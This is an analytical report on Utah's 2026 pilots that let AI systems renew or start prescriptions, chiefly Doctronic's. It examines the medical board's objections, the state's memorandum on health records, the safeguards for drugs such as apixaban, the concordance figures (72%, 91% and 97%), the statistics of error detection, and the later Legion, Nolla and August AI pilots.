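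Steinagel and Boyd responded to the complaint about consultation by saying that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch, but they did not explain why the board was not among them. They also denied that the state promotes any private company or has a stake in one. The board's different impression is understandable, because the department's January news release had announced a "groundbreaking partnership" with Doctronic.

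They described the board as advisory and invited it to do three things:

- review the pilot's data with the state, particularly concordance and escalation
- comment on future health care proposals
- suggest specialists who could review particular applications

In a footnote, they objected that the board had not adopted the letter in an open meeting, although Utah's Open and Public Meetings Act requires public bodies to deliberate and act in public.

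At the board's May 21 meeting, an assistant attorney general explained the law, and then James Sutton, one of the physician assistants who had signed the letter, asked whether the members could introduce it and vote on it. They ratified it unanimously, making it the formal position of the board and not only of 11 individuals. The vote included both public members, who had declined to sign in April. They told the meeting why they had not signed, but the minutes do not record their reasons.

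### What doctors' and pharmacists' groups thought

The American Medical Association had objected as soon as the state announced the pilot. Its chief executive, John Whyte, accepted that AI can help with administrative tasks but insisted that physicians remain responsible for clinical decisions, according to Nolan (2026), in *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs, physicians warn*. He also warned that a small error rate can harm many people as a system grows. Doctronic's founders expected tens of thousands of Utah patients in the first year. If 20,000 patients each requested one renewal and the AI wrongly approved 0.5% of the requests, 100 people would get a prescription they should not have. Doctors make such mistakes too, so judging whether 100 is a lot would also require knowing their error rate.

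Other medical organizations also commented after the board's letter. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine physicians and medical students, wrote to the board with its Utah chapter on June 25, urging it to press for strong safeguards and physician oversight. At a special board meeting a week earlier, Michelle McOmber of the Utah Medical Association said that AI should not replace care. Mark Staz of the Federation of State Medical Boards told the same meeting that the federation's guidance treats AI as a tool for clinicians, and that it has none for autonomous AI, according to the Utah Medical Board's minutes.

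The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) backed the suspension on May 13. In July, it published a letter from 11 organizations asking the federation to push medical boards across the country to oppose AI renewals until their legality and safety had been reviewed.

Pharmacists' views were mixed. Independent pharmacists had reviewed the formulary before launch, but members of Utah's Board of Pharmacy and of the medical board later raised concerns about specific drugs on it. Some pharmacists told the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy that the service was convenient when a prescription needed reauthorizing, though the office calls this feedback anecdotal. A pharmacist could hold both views, and be glad not to have to contact a doctor's office about a cholesterol drug but still not want an AI to renew a blood thinner.

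### What a dispensing record leaves out

On May 6, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published a memorandum on whether Doctronic should have to see a patient's electronic health record (EHR) before it renews a prescription, the question behind many of these objections. The AI was using Surescripts records instead. The office described an EHR as a clinical narrative and a Surescripts record as a "fill record".

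The table applies the office's comparison to the woman who takes lisinopril for her blood pressure:

| Question about her | Dispensing record | EHR |
|---|---|---|
| Does she take the drug? | Shows when she collected it | May also contain her doctor's doubts about whether she takes it |
| Are her potassium and kidney function normal? | No information | Recent results and the trend |
| Is her blood pressure now too low? | No information | Readings from her visits |
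| Has her doctor stopped the drug? | May still show the old prescription as active | The visit note or hospital discharge summary |
| Is she pregnant, or does she have new kidney disease? | No information | Her list of current conditions |
| Has she reacted badly to a drug? | At most, a gap in collections | A description of the reaction |

The AI can ask her about all of these, but she may not know the answers or realize that a new diagnosis affects an old prescription. One of the office's examples is a patient on an antidepressant who has since been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, which can make some antidepressants risky.

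### How doctors renew prescriptions without the full record

The office then argued that ordinary renewals often happen without this information. About 96% of US hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians used certified EHR systems in 2021, but the systems often do not exchange records. Emergency doctors may have only Surescripts and what the patient tells them. Telehealth companies renew long-term prescriptions for people they have never treated before. In primary care, a doctor covering for a colleague may work through a queue of requests without reviewing each one closely. The office admitted that it had no precise national data on how closely clinicians review each request.

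It also acknowledged two weaknesses in its comparison. First, an emergency doctor can examine the patient and a local pharmacist may know her, which makes up for some of the missing information in a way that a written chat with an AI does not. Second, a full record matters most in treating long-term illness, which is what the pilot is for.

Doctronic's AI also had no patient chart to open. A hurried doctor in a clinic may not open the chart either, but can do so if something looks odd.

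### Three options for medical records

The office considered three policies:

- **Option A, a requirement.** Doctronic could renew a prescription only if it retrieved the patient's EHR through a recognized exchange network, or if the patient agreed to a free telehealth appointment with a Doctronic clinician on the first or second visit to the platform. The appointment would create a new record.
- **Option B, encouragement.** Doctronic would have to recommend one of these two steps on the first or second visit. Patients could decline and still get a renewal, but Doctronic would record why they declined.
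- **Option C, no change.**

It recommended Option B for three reasons. It thought a requirement would add little safety, because the formulary already left out the drugs for which an EHR matters most. It considered the information available under Option B comparable to what several established services use. It also wanted the data the pilot would produce, including patients' reasons for not sharing their records.

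The office's main argument against Option A was that it feared Option A would exclude many of the people the pilot could help most. It cited an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. But under Option A, a patient with no existing record could take the free appointment. The option would have excluded only people who refused both steps or could not manage a video call.

The office did not discuss what Option A would cost Doctronic. If 500 of 1,000 patients needed a free appointment, Doctronic would give away $19,500 in $39 visits and collect only $4,000 in $4 renewal fees. Requiring free appointments might therefore have made the service unworkable at its current price, which would have been a stronger argument for Option B than the one about patients without a doctor.

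Option A would not have guaranteed better information either. A telehealth clinician can question the patient and order a blood test, but a record created that day does not contain last year's results.

### Did the formulary already exclude drugs that need blood tests?

The office's first reason depends on a factual claim. It wrote that the formulary "explicitly excludes" drugs requiring routine laboratory monitoring, and cited the agreement as its source. However, the only drugs the agreement's text explicitly excludes are controlled substances, and its list of approved drugs includes several that doctors routinely monitor with blood tests:

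- levothyroxine, which requires thyroid tests
- furosemide, a diuretic that can lower potassium and affect the kidneys
- apixaban, a blood thinner whose correct dose can depend on kidney function
- metformin, which patients with poor kidney function may have to stop

The claim also conflicts with the rest of the memorandum. The office gave metformin as an example of a drug for which kidney results matter, and later proposed laboratory requirements for apixaban and chlorthalidone. Doctronic's workflow has a step for asking whether patients have completed the appropriate laboratory tests, which would make little sense if none of the drugs needed any.

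The formulary does exclude some of the drugs for which missing results are most dangerous. It leaves out lithium, digoxin and methotrexate, which can become toxic and need particularly careful monitoring. The office also reported that the state had followed clinical experts' advice to remove several riskier drugs before launch. But these exclusions are not enough to show that access to an EHR would add little.

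### The proposed safeguards

The office partly addressed this problem itself by proposing extra rules for the drugs that members of the medical and pharmacy boards had criticized:

| Drug | Main concern | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Flecainide | It can cause dangerous heart rhythms | Remove it, and other drugs of its type, from the formulary |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel | Bleeding | Screening questions before each renewal, scheduled physician visits and current laboratory values |
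| Prednisone and methylprednisolone, short courses | The patient may repeat a treatment meant to end | No autonomous renewal |
| Prednisone, long-term use | High blood sugar, bone loss and suppressed adrenal glands | A physician visit at day 60 and every three months after that |
| Chlorthalidone, a diuretic | Abnormal levels of potassium or sodium | A blood test on file within 30 days of the first renewal and a physician visit at day 90 |

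The office did not propose similar rules for furosemide, although it is also a diuretic and raises much the same concern. It also proposed no new rules for levothyroxine, metformin or lisinopril. The office seems to have started from the drugs board members had named rather than reviewing every drug that needs monitoring.

### One patient on apixaban

Suppose a man with atrial fibrillation takes 5 milligrams of apixaban twice a day to prevent a stroke. He has just turned 80, and a blood test last month showed that his creatinine, a measure of kidney function, had risen from 1.2 to 1.6. Doctors normally halve the dose when a patient with this condition meets two of three criteria: an age of at least 80, a weight of 60 kilograms or less, and a creatinine level of at least 1.5. He now meets two, so he should be taking 2.5 milligrams twice a day.

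Under the October workflow, his bottle and his Surescripts record both show 5 milligrams, so the AI finds no conflict. He feels well and truthfully answers that he has had his blood test, but nobody has told him what the result means for his dose. The AI has his age but not his creatinine level, so it could renew the higher dose for 90 days.

Under the May proposal, his renewals would work like this:

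1. Before every renewal, the AI asks about unusual bruising, black stools, blood in his urine, coughing up blood and cuts that won't stop bleeding. It also asks about signs of bleeding in the brain, new use of aspirin or drugs such as ibuprofen, and any recent or planned procedure.
2. If he answers yes to any of these, the case goes to a physician.
3. If he answers no to all of them, his first renewal covers 30 days.
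4. At around day 90, he must see a physician, who checks his kidney function and whether he still needs the drug.
5. After that, a physician reviews his case twice a year.
6. Doctronic must have current laboratory values on file before it releases the drug.

The questions would not reveal his problem, because he has no symptoms. The laboratory requirement could, if the result is recent and the AI or a physician compares it with the dosing criteria. The office did not define "current". If Doctronic accepted a year-old test, the result would show a creatinine of 1.2 and nothing would appear wrong.

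For these drugs, the office's requirement also goes beyond Option B. The man may decline to share his EHR, but he still has to get his results to Doctronic.

Under the rule, Doctronic cannot renew the man's prescription if he runs out of tablets on a Friday and has no recent result on file. Stopping apixaban raises his risk of a stroke. The office did not propose a short bridging supply for such cases, though his pharmacist might be able to help under Utah's emergency refill rule.

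### Which changes the state made

In June, Boyd's office gave the board a presentation titled *Healthcare AI*. It listed several improvements to the pilot, including stronger requirements for electronic health records and continuity of care, the removal of one drug, and a clearer process for "certain drugs". It did not name the drugs or describe the process. The office had also arranged for an outside party to validate Doctronic's data, and the company's terms of service had changed.

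The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's public answers to common questions, which it had updated by October, are more specific about the contract. They list two changes:

- Flecainide and butalbital are no longer on the formulary.
- Each medication group now needs 250 filled prescriptions of its own before it can move to phase two, and the office must still approve the move.

The memorandum had not proposed removing butalbital, a sedative that can cause dependence and is used in some headache medicines. Since the June presentation mentioned only one removal, the state probably removed the two drugs at different times.

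The second change may protect patients on blood thinners more than is obvious. Under the original threshold, 250 renewals of allergy tablets and cholesterol drugs could have moved the whole formulary into phase two, even if physicians had seen the AI handle very few apixaban renewals. If the new groups match the formulary's nine classes, the five blood thinners must now reach 250 renewals as a group.

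The state has not publicly confirmed that it adopted the apixaban schedule, the limits on corticosteroids or the blood test for chlorthalidone. The listed contract changes do not include them, but Doctronic may still have followed them. The office had asked the company to document that the safeguards were in place, and Doctronic could add screening questions without amending the contract. The "clearer process" in the June presentation may refer to these rules. Until the state publishes the current protocol, patients and pharmacists cannot tell whether the AI must have a kidney test result before it renews apixaban.

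### The board's new role

The board ratified the letter in May and also voted to meet with the AI office about how to regulate medical AI safely. They met on June 18, with guests from the Federation of State Medical Boards, the Utah Medical Association, Stanford and other institutions. Sutton complained there that the discussion had started with how to use AI in this way and skipped whether to do so at all. Jonathan Olsen, a physician on the board, suggested a working group.

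According to slides titled *AI in Clinical Medicine*, the group would review what each AI system is supposed to do, the evidence that the system is competent, and the plans for oversight and monitoring, and then make recommendations to the board. The board has since created the group, and the Utah Medical Licensing Board's *Agenda* (2026) for September 17 includes an update on the group's work.

The AI office says the group now meets with it regularly and sees proposals before the state approves them. The office also consults an advisory network of outside experts, including Michelle Mello, the Stanford law professor who in March criticized the lack of an independent evaluation plan.

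This meets the board's complaint about late notice, at least for future pilots. The board still has no veto, because OAIP and DOPL decide whether to sign an agreement. The workload could also limit the board's influence. In June, the office asked for help evaluating about 40 new proposals. If all of them reached the extended stage, at 20 to 50 pages each, the reviewers would have to read 800 to 2,000 pages.

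## What the pilot's results show so far

The board's working group needs evidence about how well the AI decides, but little exists yet. Before the launch, Doctronic compared its AI with human clinicians in urgent care. Since then, the state has published a short status update and a data sheet on the pilot's first five months.

### Doctronic's study of 500 urgent care visits

*Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 consecutive online urgent care visits from the first week of March 2025. The patients' median age was 39, and the most common conditions were sinusitis, flu and bronchitis. Each patient first had a text chat with the AI, which wrote a note with several possible diagnoses and a plan. A clinician then saw the patient by video and wrote a separate note.

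The first judge was another language model, OpenAI's GPT-4, which compared the two notes without being told which was which. It found that:

- the first diagnosis matched in 81% of cases
- at least one of the AI's top four diagnoses matched the clinician's in 95.4%
- the treatment plans were compatible in 99.2% (496 of 500)

A physician then reviewed the 97 cases in which GPT-4 had found different first diagnoses. In 36 of them, the diagnoses were the same but worded differently, and counting these as matches would raise the agreement to about 88%. The physician preferred the AI's note in 35 cases and the clinician's in 9, and could not decide in the other 17. This is the study's most favorable result for the AI, but it rests on the opinion of one person, who could tell from their style which notes the AI had written.

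The 99.2% figure depends on a generous definition of "compatible". In one case in the study's appendix, the AI thought a woman's sore throat was probably viral and suggested antibiotics only if a test confirmed strep. The clinician diagnosed strep and decided to treat it. GPT-4 still counted the two plans as a match.

The clinicians also received the AI's note before they met the patient, so the note may have influenced their diagnosis. Hayat and colleagues, who all own shares in Doctronic, acknowledge this and add that their findings show "agreement, not accuracy", because nobody followed the patients to check whether the diagnoses were right.

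This was a test of urgent care, not of renewals. Urgent care mainly requires working out what is wrong with the patient, whereas a renewal starts with an existing diagnosis and requires checking whether anything has changed that makes the drug unsafe or ineffective. An AI can be very good at recognizing sinusitis and still renew lisinopril for a woman whose potassium is too high.

Agreement is also easier to achieve with renewals. Clinicians in the Mayo Clinic study approved 90% of requests for blood pressure drugs, so a program that approved every request would have agreed with them 90% of the time. A proper test would need many requests that a careful doctor would refuse.

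Utah officials said the 500-case analysis helped inform their decision to go ahead, according to Medical Economics (2026). The analysis found no invented diagnoses or unsupported treatments. It was reasonable to take this as evidence that the AI can interview patients and rarely invents facts, but it was weak evidence that the AI can renew prescriptions safely.

### The state's first update

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published a status update about three months after the service went live. By then, the office had received two monthly reports from Doctronic, and neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. The office had also received customer support questions unrelated to safety, which it passed on to Doctronic. The update does not state how many patients had used the service or how many requests the AI had handled.

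Doctronic analyzed the cases in which its AI and the physicians disagreed, and rated them on a published scale of medical risk. All the reported cases were rated "no risk", "minor risk" or "minor-to-moderate risk". The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) calls the method "an established academic scoring procedure" but does not name it. In June, the AI office's slides for the medical board, *Healthcare AI*, described the risk in these disagreements as "generally mild".

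These ratings are some of the most useful evidence from the pilot because they concern what might have happened if no physician had checked the AI's work. However, Doctronic supplied the analysis, and it covers only the problems that a physician noticed. If the AI and the physician both missed a dangerous drug interaction, there was no disagreement to rate.

An outside security test found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse, but the office concluded that the pilot's safeguards substantially limit the risk to typical users.

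### Where the 72% and 97% figures come from

According to a data sheet that Utah's AI office published in May 2026, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians found 97% of those recommendations appropriate. *Doc in a Box* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, gave both figures and called the results "very reasonable".

The 97% concordance figure is correct, but it counts every case in which at least one of two physicians approved the recommendation, which is not the usual measure. According to Fierce Healthcare, the first physician to review a recommendation agreed with it in 91% of cases. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* explains that in the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results. A second physician then reviewed those cases and usually thought the extra information was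 unnecessary.

The second physicians reviewed only the cases that the first ones had not approved, so their review could only raise the score. They would probably have questioned some of the approved cases too, so 91% is the fairer figure to compare with other systems. In later pilots that let an AI start new treatments, Utah requires at least 95% agreement before a company can apply for lighter review. Doctronic's AI would meet that standard at 97% but not at 91%.

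In the remaining 28% of cases, the AI did not recommend renewal and the patient got a telehealth appointment. Physicians agreed with 69% of these escalations and considered the other 31% overly cautious.

The percentages are easier to interpret together. For every 1,000 requests, they work out roughly as follows, counting only the first physician's opinion:

| | Physician would renew | Physician wanted more information | Total |
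|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| AI escalated | 87 | 193 | 280 |
| Total | 742 | 258 | 1,000 |

The AI and the physician agreed on 848 of the 1,000 requests, or about 85%. A program that recommended every renewal would have agreed with the physician on 742. Of the 258 requests where the physician wanted more information, the AI escalated 193, or about three-quarters. Without physician review, the other 65 prescriptions would have gone to the pharmacy.

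The second physicians sided with the AI in about 43 of the 65 cases. In the other 22 or so, both physicians wanted more information than the AI did. Even those patients would not necessarily have been harmed, because the blood tests doctors ask for often come back normal.

### How far to trust the 91%

The physicians used the information the AI had gathered to judge whether a renewal was appropriate. A high score therefore can't resolve the medical board's main objection, which was that this information may be incomplete.

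The disagreements give the board's objection some support, since some of the physicians who hesitated wanted laboratory results. The pilot's physicians would have renewed about 74% of the requests right away, compared with 90% at the Mayo Clinic, where clinicians could open the patient's chart. The missing records could explain part of the gap, though the patients and drugs also differed, and Doctronic's physicians may have been more careful. The state proposed its new rules on health records in the same month it published these figures, so the figures cannot show whether the rules help.

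Doctronic's own physicians reviewed recommendations the AI had already made, which may have influenced their judgment, as it may have influenced the clinicians in the urgent care study. A review by outside physicians who decided each case before seeing the AI's answer would be more convincing.

According to the AI office's slides, the reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. If this is right, it is a strong defense of the 91%, because two careful doctors will sometimes differ about whether a patient needs a blood test first, and no system could agree with both of them all the time. But the slides give no numbers for this comparison. A proper comparison would require two physicians to review the same cases independently, including those where the first physician agreed with the AI.

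Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small, but neither it nor TechTarget reports the number of cases. If there were 250 requests, the AI would have recommended about 180 renewals, and the 95% confidence interval around the 91% would run from about 86% to 94%. With 100 requests, the interval would run from about 83% to 96%.

No results from the office's independent evaluation were publicly known by early December 2026.

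Adam Oskowitz, the physician who co-founded Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests, based on the cases where it was too cautious. This would help patients who now have to wait for an appointment they don't need. The difficulty is approving the 87 overcautious cases in the table without also approving the 193 where caution was justified. If the AI approved half of the first group and 5% of the second, about 44 more patients would get a quick renewal and about 10 more questionable renewals would go through.

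The state is in no hurry to make the system less cautious. In its data sheet, it describes overcaution as "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. Stanford law professor Michelle Mello has warned that once people have accepted an AI tool, its maker may be able to change it significantly without the scrutiny it first received, according to TechTarget. Any retuned version should at least be checked against old cases, because the 91% figure applies to the version that physicians reviewed in the pilot's first five months.

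### Why a safe first phase says little about the AI alone

If no patient is harmed while physicians approve every renewal, that is good evidence that the AI and the physicians are safe together, but much weaker evidence that the AI is safe on its own.

If the AI recommended renewing apixaban for ten patients who were bleeding internally, and physicians stopped all ten renewals, the safety record would look the same as if the AI had made no mistakes. Judging the AI alone requires assessing how bad the recommendations that physicians stopped were. The risk ratings are meant to measure this, so it would be valuable for the state to publish them in full, with the number of cases in each category and the drugs involved.

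The record may also miss some of the harm that does occur, since Doctronic has to report only the injuries it learns of.

**What 250 cases can rule out.** Even a perfect record leaves a lot of uncertainty when the sample is small. Suppose physicians check 250 independent renewals and find no serious errors. If the true rate of serious errors is *p*, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)^250. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1.2%, so 1.2% is the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result. A quick way to get nearly the same answer is to divide 3 by the number of cases:

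| Renewals checked, with no serious error | Highest plausible rate | Errors per 20,000 renewals at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 240 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 48 |

The true rate could be far lower than these limits, or even zero. But 250 cases without a serious error are too few to distinguish a very safe system from one that makes a serious error in every hundred renewals.

The calculation also assumes that the physicians recognize every serious error. If they recognize only half, the limits double to 2.4% and 0.48%. Missed errors are a concern when neither the physician nor the AI has the patient's laboratory results.

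The cases also have to be independent, and some of them probably aren't. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare that many patients come back almost immediately to renew a second or third prescription. Two renewals for the same patient depend on the same medical history and its gaps, so they provide less information than renewals for two different patients. The original agreement counted 250 patients, but the current rule counts 250 filled prescriptions in each medication group.

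The current rule is still a clear improvement for the riskier drugs. If its groups are the formulary's nine classes, physicians must review 2,250 renewals. If they find no serious errors, the upper limit on the serious error rate would be about 0.13% for the whole formulary, but still 1.2% for each class.

Drug classes with few renewals may take a long time to reach 250. If Doctronic handled 100 renewals a month and 5% of them were for blood thinners, that class would take 50 months, longer than the three years an agreement can last. At 1,000 renewals a month, it would take five months.

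### How many errors would a sample catch?

In phase three, physicians would review only 5–10% of renewals each month. If 0.1% of renewals, or 10 in 10,000, were seriously wrong, phase two could easily miss it, since even 1,250 cases without a serious error would leave an upper limit of 0.24% on the error rate.

With a 5% random sample, each of the 10 errors has a 95% chance of being left out. The chance that the sample misses all of them is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so physicians would find at least one about 40% of the time. A larger sample does better, at a cost in physicians' time:

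| Share reviewed | Renewals reviewed | Chance of finding at least one of the 10 errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 40% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 65% |
| 26% | 2,600 | 95% |

Reviewing a sample of renewals is more likely to catch an error over time. If Doctronic handled 10,000 renewals a month with the same error rate, reviewing 5% of them would have a 79% chance of finding at least one error within three months, but by then 30 patients would have received a seriously wrong renewal.

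Finding one error can help Doctronic find others, because software tends to repeat its mistakes and the company logs every decision. If a physician finds that the AI ignored a drug interaction, the company can search its records for every patient taking the same combination of drugs. This is harder to do with human doctors, whose mistakes follow less of a pattern.

Choosing cases by risk would probably help more than enlarging the random sample. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 renewals are for blood thinners, and 8 of the 10 serious errors are among them. A physician who reviewed all 500 would see all 8 errors and do no more work than reviewing the 5% sample takes. Some random checks would still be necessary, because errors can also occur in renewals of drugs that everyone considers safe.

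### Is there evidence that patients benefit?

The evidence so far is only anecdotal. People have told the AI office that the service works in several languages and at any hour, answers requests immediately and sometimes takes a more thorough medical history. Pavelle told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that patients who had run out of medication and waited days for a refill showed strong early interest. He also told Fierce Healthcare that repeat use is "off the charts". These reports suggest that patients find the service convenient, which has some value, but they don't show that patients are healthier or miss fewer doses.

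In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy described the benefits as prospective and wrote that the safety and effectiveness of AI renewals "currently cannot be characterized with confidence".

One reason it gave was that nobody knew what kind of patients chose to use the service. If most early users were healthy 35-year-olds renewing birth control pills, good results would be weak evidence of how well the service works for an 80-year-old on apixaban. If most had no doctor, the pilot might do more good than an average figure suggested, but it might also carry more risk.

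Comparing patients before and after they use the service would be misleading. People tend to look for a renewal service when they have run out of tablets or are about to, so their supply would usually improve afterwards even if they had gone elsewhere. It would be better to use pharmacy records to compare them with similar patients who also ran out of refills but did not use Doctronic. Utah could also have offered the service to a randomly chosen group first, much as CMS keeps some ACCESS applicants in a control group.

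As of early December 2026, there was no known peer-reviewed study of the pilot's results. Medical journals have published commentaries, including one by Gerke and colleagues in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and one by Mello in *JAMA Health Forum*. Gerke and colleagues asked whether the pilot "targets a clinically meaningful problem", according to an excerpt in Guts and Growth's *AI Pilot Prescription Renewal in Utah*. They accept that AI renewals could help in carefully defined settings, particularly if the renewals lead patients to take their medication more reliably, according to Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot*.

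### The pilot in December 2026

The pilot's phase was last clearly confirmed in public in July. Physicians were still reviewing every renewal, and Doctronic expected to fully automate renewals soon, Perrone reported. By early December, neither the company nor the state was known to have announced that any medication group had reached phase two. So as far as the public record shows, the AI has not yet sent a renewal to a pharmacy without a physician's approval.

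The number of patients is also unknown, because neither the state's update nor the press reports on the data sheet give a total.

The pilot's initial 12-month term ended around October 24. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) still included Doctronic among the state's pilots on October 9. An extension requires a new decision from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, and none was publicly known by early December.

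If the office did not extend the agreement, DOPL's promise has lapsed and Doctronic is no longer allowed to let its AI authorize renewals. The company could probably still offer something like phase one, in which its software interviews the patient and a licensed physician writes the prescription, because that is close to ordinary telehealth. Patients might hardly notice the difference, but the state would stop receiving monthly reports.

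The office's annual report to the legislature, due before November 30, is a public document and covers the agreements in place.

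## Later agreements in Utah and action in other states

While physicians were still checking every Doctronic renewal, Utah let other companies give AI a similar or larger role. In March 2026 the state signed an agreement with Legion Health covering psychiatric drugs. In October it announced three more pilots, one of which lets an AI start a treatment. Some other states have their own testing programs, and a few have passed laws that reserve certain clinical work or titles for licensed people.

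### Legion Health and psychiatric drugs

Legion is a psychiatry clinic that combines licensed clinicians with AI. According to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026), the company signed its 12-month agreement in mid-March. The AI may renew drugs such as fluoxetine, sertraline and bupropion for Utah residents who are in the state at the time. It may not diagnose, change a dose or switch a patient to another drug.

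Legion's agreement excludes controlled substances, antipsychotics, lithium and valproate. It also excludes any drug that needs new laboratory work or an electrocardiogram for safe renewal. Doctronic's agreement has no such general rule, and its formulary includes several drugs that doctors monitor with blood tests. Legion's rule avoids much, but not all, of the dispute over missing laboratory results. Citalopram, which is on Legion's list, can disturb the heart's rhythm at high doses. Some patients who take it need an electrocardiogram, and the AI has to identify them from what they report.

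Legion also requires patients to be stable, to be on a treatment plan with a licensed psychiatrist, and to have had no psychiatric hospital stay in the past year, according to PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients*. Doctronic's formulary includes some of the same drugs, such as sertraline, with no such condition. A woman who left a psychiatric hospital eight months ago therefore cannot renew sertraline through Legion's AI, but she might be able to through Doctronic's, depending on its questions and her answers.

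The state justified the agreement by citing the shortage of mental health care. In its summary of the agreement, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy estimates that up to 500,000 residents lack adequate access. But the patients who qualify already have a plan from a psychiatrist. The pilot can help people without a psychiatrist only indirectly, if clinicians use the time they save to take on new patients.

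As with Doctronic, physicians review Legion's first 250 requests before anything goes to the pharmacy, and the next 1,000 afterwards. Legion must also meet passing scores, which Doctronic's October 2025 agreement did not set. Physicians must agree with the AI in more than 98% of the first group (at most four disagreements) and more than 99% of the second (at most nine). Both of Doctronic's published scores, 91% and 97%, would have failed the first test.

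The difficulty of reaching these scores depends on the patients. If physicians would renew 97 out of 100 prescriptions for stable people who already tolerate their drugs, a program that approved everything would have about a one in eight chance of passing the first test by luck. It would almost certainly fail the second test, with about 30 disagreements, but by then it would be sending renewals without prior approval.

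The AI must pass a case to a clinician if it finds signs of suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy, severe side effects or worsening symptoms. TechRepublic reports that urgent cases should reach a clinician's queue within 24 business hours. If a working day has eight hours, a patient who reports suicidal thoughts on a Friday afternoon might not be in the queue until Wednesday. The state's summary describes escalation as immediate, and Legion may well act much faster, but the limit is too loose for a psychiatric emergency.

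Legion's agreement runs until about mid-March 2027.

### Nolla Health and a first prescription for acne

Utah announced new clinical pilots and outside evaluators on October 5, 2026 (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). The three pilots could eventually provide care plans and drugs without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*).

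Nolla Health's pilot began the same day and runs for a year. Adults in Utah pay a discounted $4.99 a month. According to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), a patient verifies her identity, gives consent, fills out a questionnaire and scans her face from five angles. Within 10 to 15 minutes, the AI produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. It checks on her weekly and refers her to a clinician if the treatment isn't working.

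The AI may diagnose only mild to moderate acne and prescribe only creams and gels from an approved list that includes tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy bars it from ordering any oral drug, including the acne drug isotretinoin, which can cause severe birth defects. The system must block or escalate patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne.

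### Why starting a drug is a different decision

In *AI Prescribing Has Entered the Chat*, Saag considers renewals a sensible place to begin because a clinician has already made the diagnosis, chosen the drug and confirmed that the patient tolerates it. For a first prescription, the AI has to make the diagnosis and choose the drug itself.

The patient's answers are also less reliable. In an interview with Healthesystems, a company that manages drug benefits, Sacalis says of Utah's renewal pilot that someone who has taken a drug for years knows how she normally feels on it. Sacalis adds that self-reporting may be less feasible for a first diagnosis or treatment decision.

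Suppose a 35-year-old woman has red bumps on her cheeks and believes she has acne. She may have rosacea, which can look similar. Azelaic acid can help with both, but tretinoin may irritate skin with rosacea. Her belief could skew her questionnaire answers and mislead the AI, so a correct diagnosis depends heavily on the photographs.

A mistake here would probably cause a few weeks of sore skin. If an AI renews the wrong dose of the blood thinner apixaban, the patient could have a serious bleed. The harm from an error depends at least as much on the drug as on whether the AI is starting or renewing it, although starting a drug is usually the harder decision.

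### How physicians check Nolla's AI

Nolla's pilot has three stages:

1. Two physicians independently review every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. This stage lasts at least four weeks.
2. The AI issues prescriptions directly to up to 500 patients, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. This stage lasts at least eight weeks.
3. A physician reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every case with an escalation or a side effect.

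To advance, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. The state's AI office also requires that the AI never miss a case it should have blocked. The office describes this requirement as a record across "hundreds of cases", but the first stage has 100 patients, and the two numbers are hard to reconcile unless many patients get more than one prescription.

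Two physicians judge every case in the first stage, so the state can measure how often they agree with each other and compare that rate with the AI's score. Doctronic's review did not properly allow this comparison.

Nolla could not have begun issuing prescriptions directly before November 2, 2026, and cannot reach the third stage before December 28.

Nolla has more relevant evidence than Doctronic had at its launch. It reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's treatment recommendations in real cases, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Zaid Fadul, its chief medical adviser, told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*). Both figures come from the company, and agreement is easier to reach when there are only a few creams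 to choose from.

Nolla Health has also sold an acne app in more than 40 states for $59 a month, with clinicians overseeing the care. The gap between that price and the $4.99 it charges in Utah suggests how much cheaper this care might become if physicians no longer handled each case. But $4.99 can hardly cover two physician reviews, so Nolla is probably losing money on its Utah patients for now.

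Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked in ASCO AI in Oncology whether Nolla's system is a medical device and, if so, whether it had the FDA's permission before the pilot began. There is a stronger argument that Nolla's system is a device than that Doctronic's is, because Nolla's AI analyzes photographs of a patient's face to assess a disease, which rules out the exclusion for decision software. Nolla says it has regulatory authorization, but what it describes is authorization from Utah.

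### August AI, Expect Fitness and the health systems

Neither of the other two October pilots had begun by October 8. August AI, a health companion app, will renew routine prescriptions under the same general rules as Doctronic and Legion. A physician will review every renewal in the first phase. Expect Fitness will use AI to design pelvic floor exercises and care plans for adult women. Like Nolla's pilot, its pilot lets an AI assess a patient and plan new treatment, but it involves no drugs.

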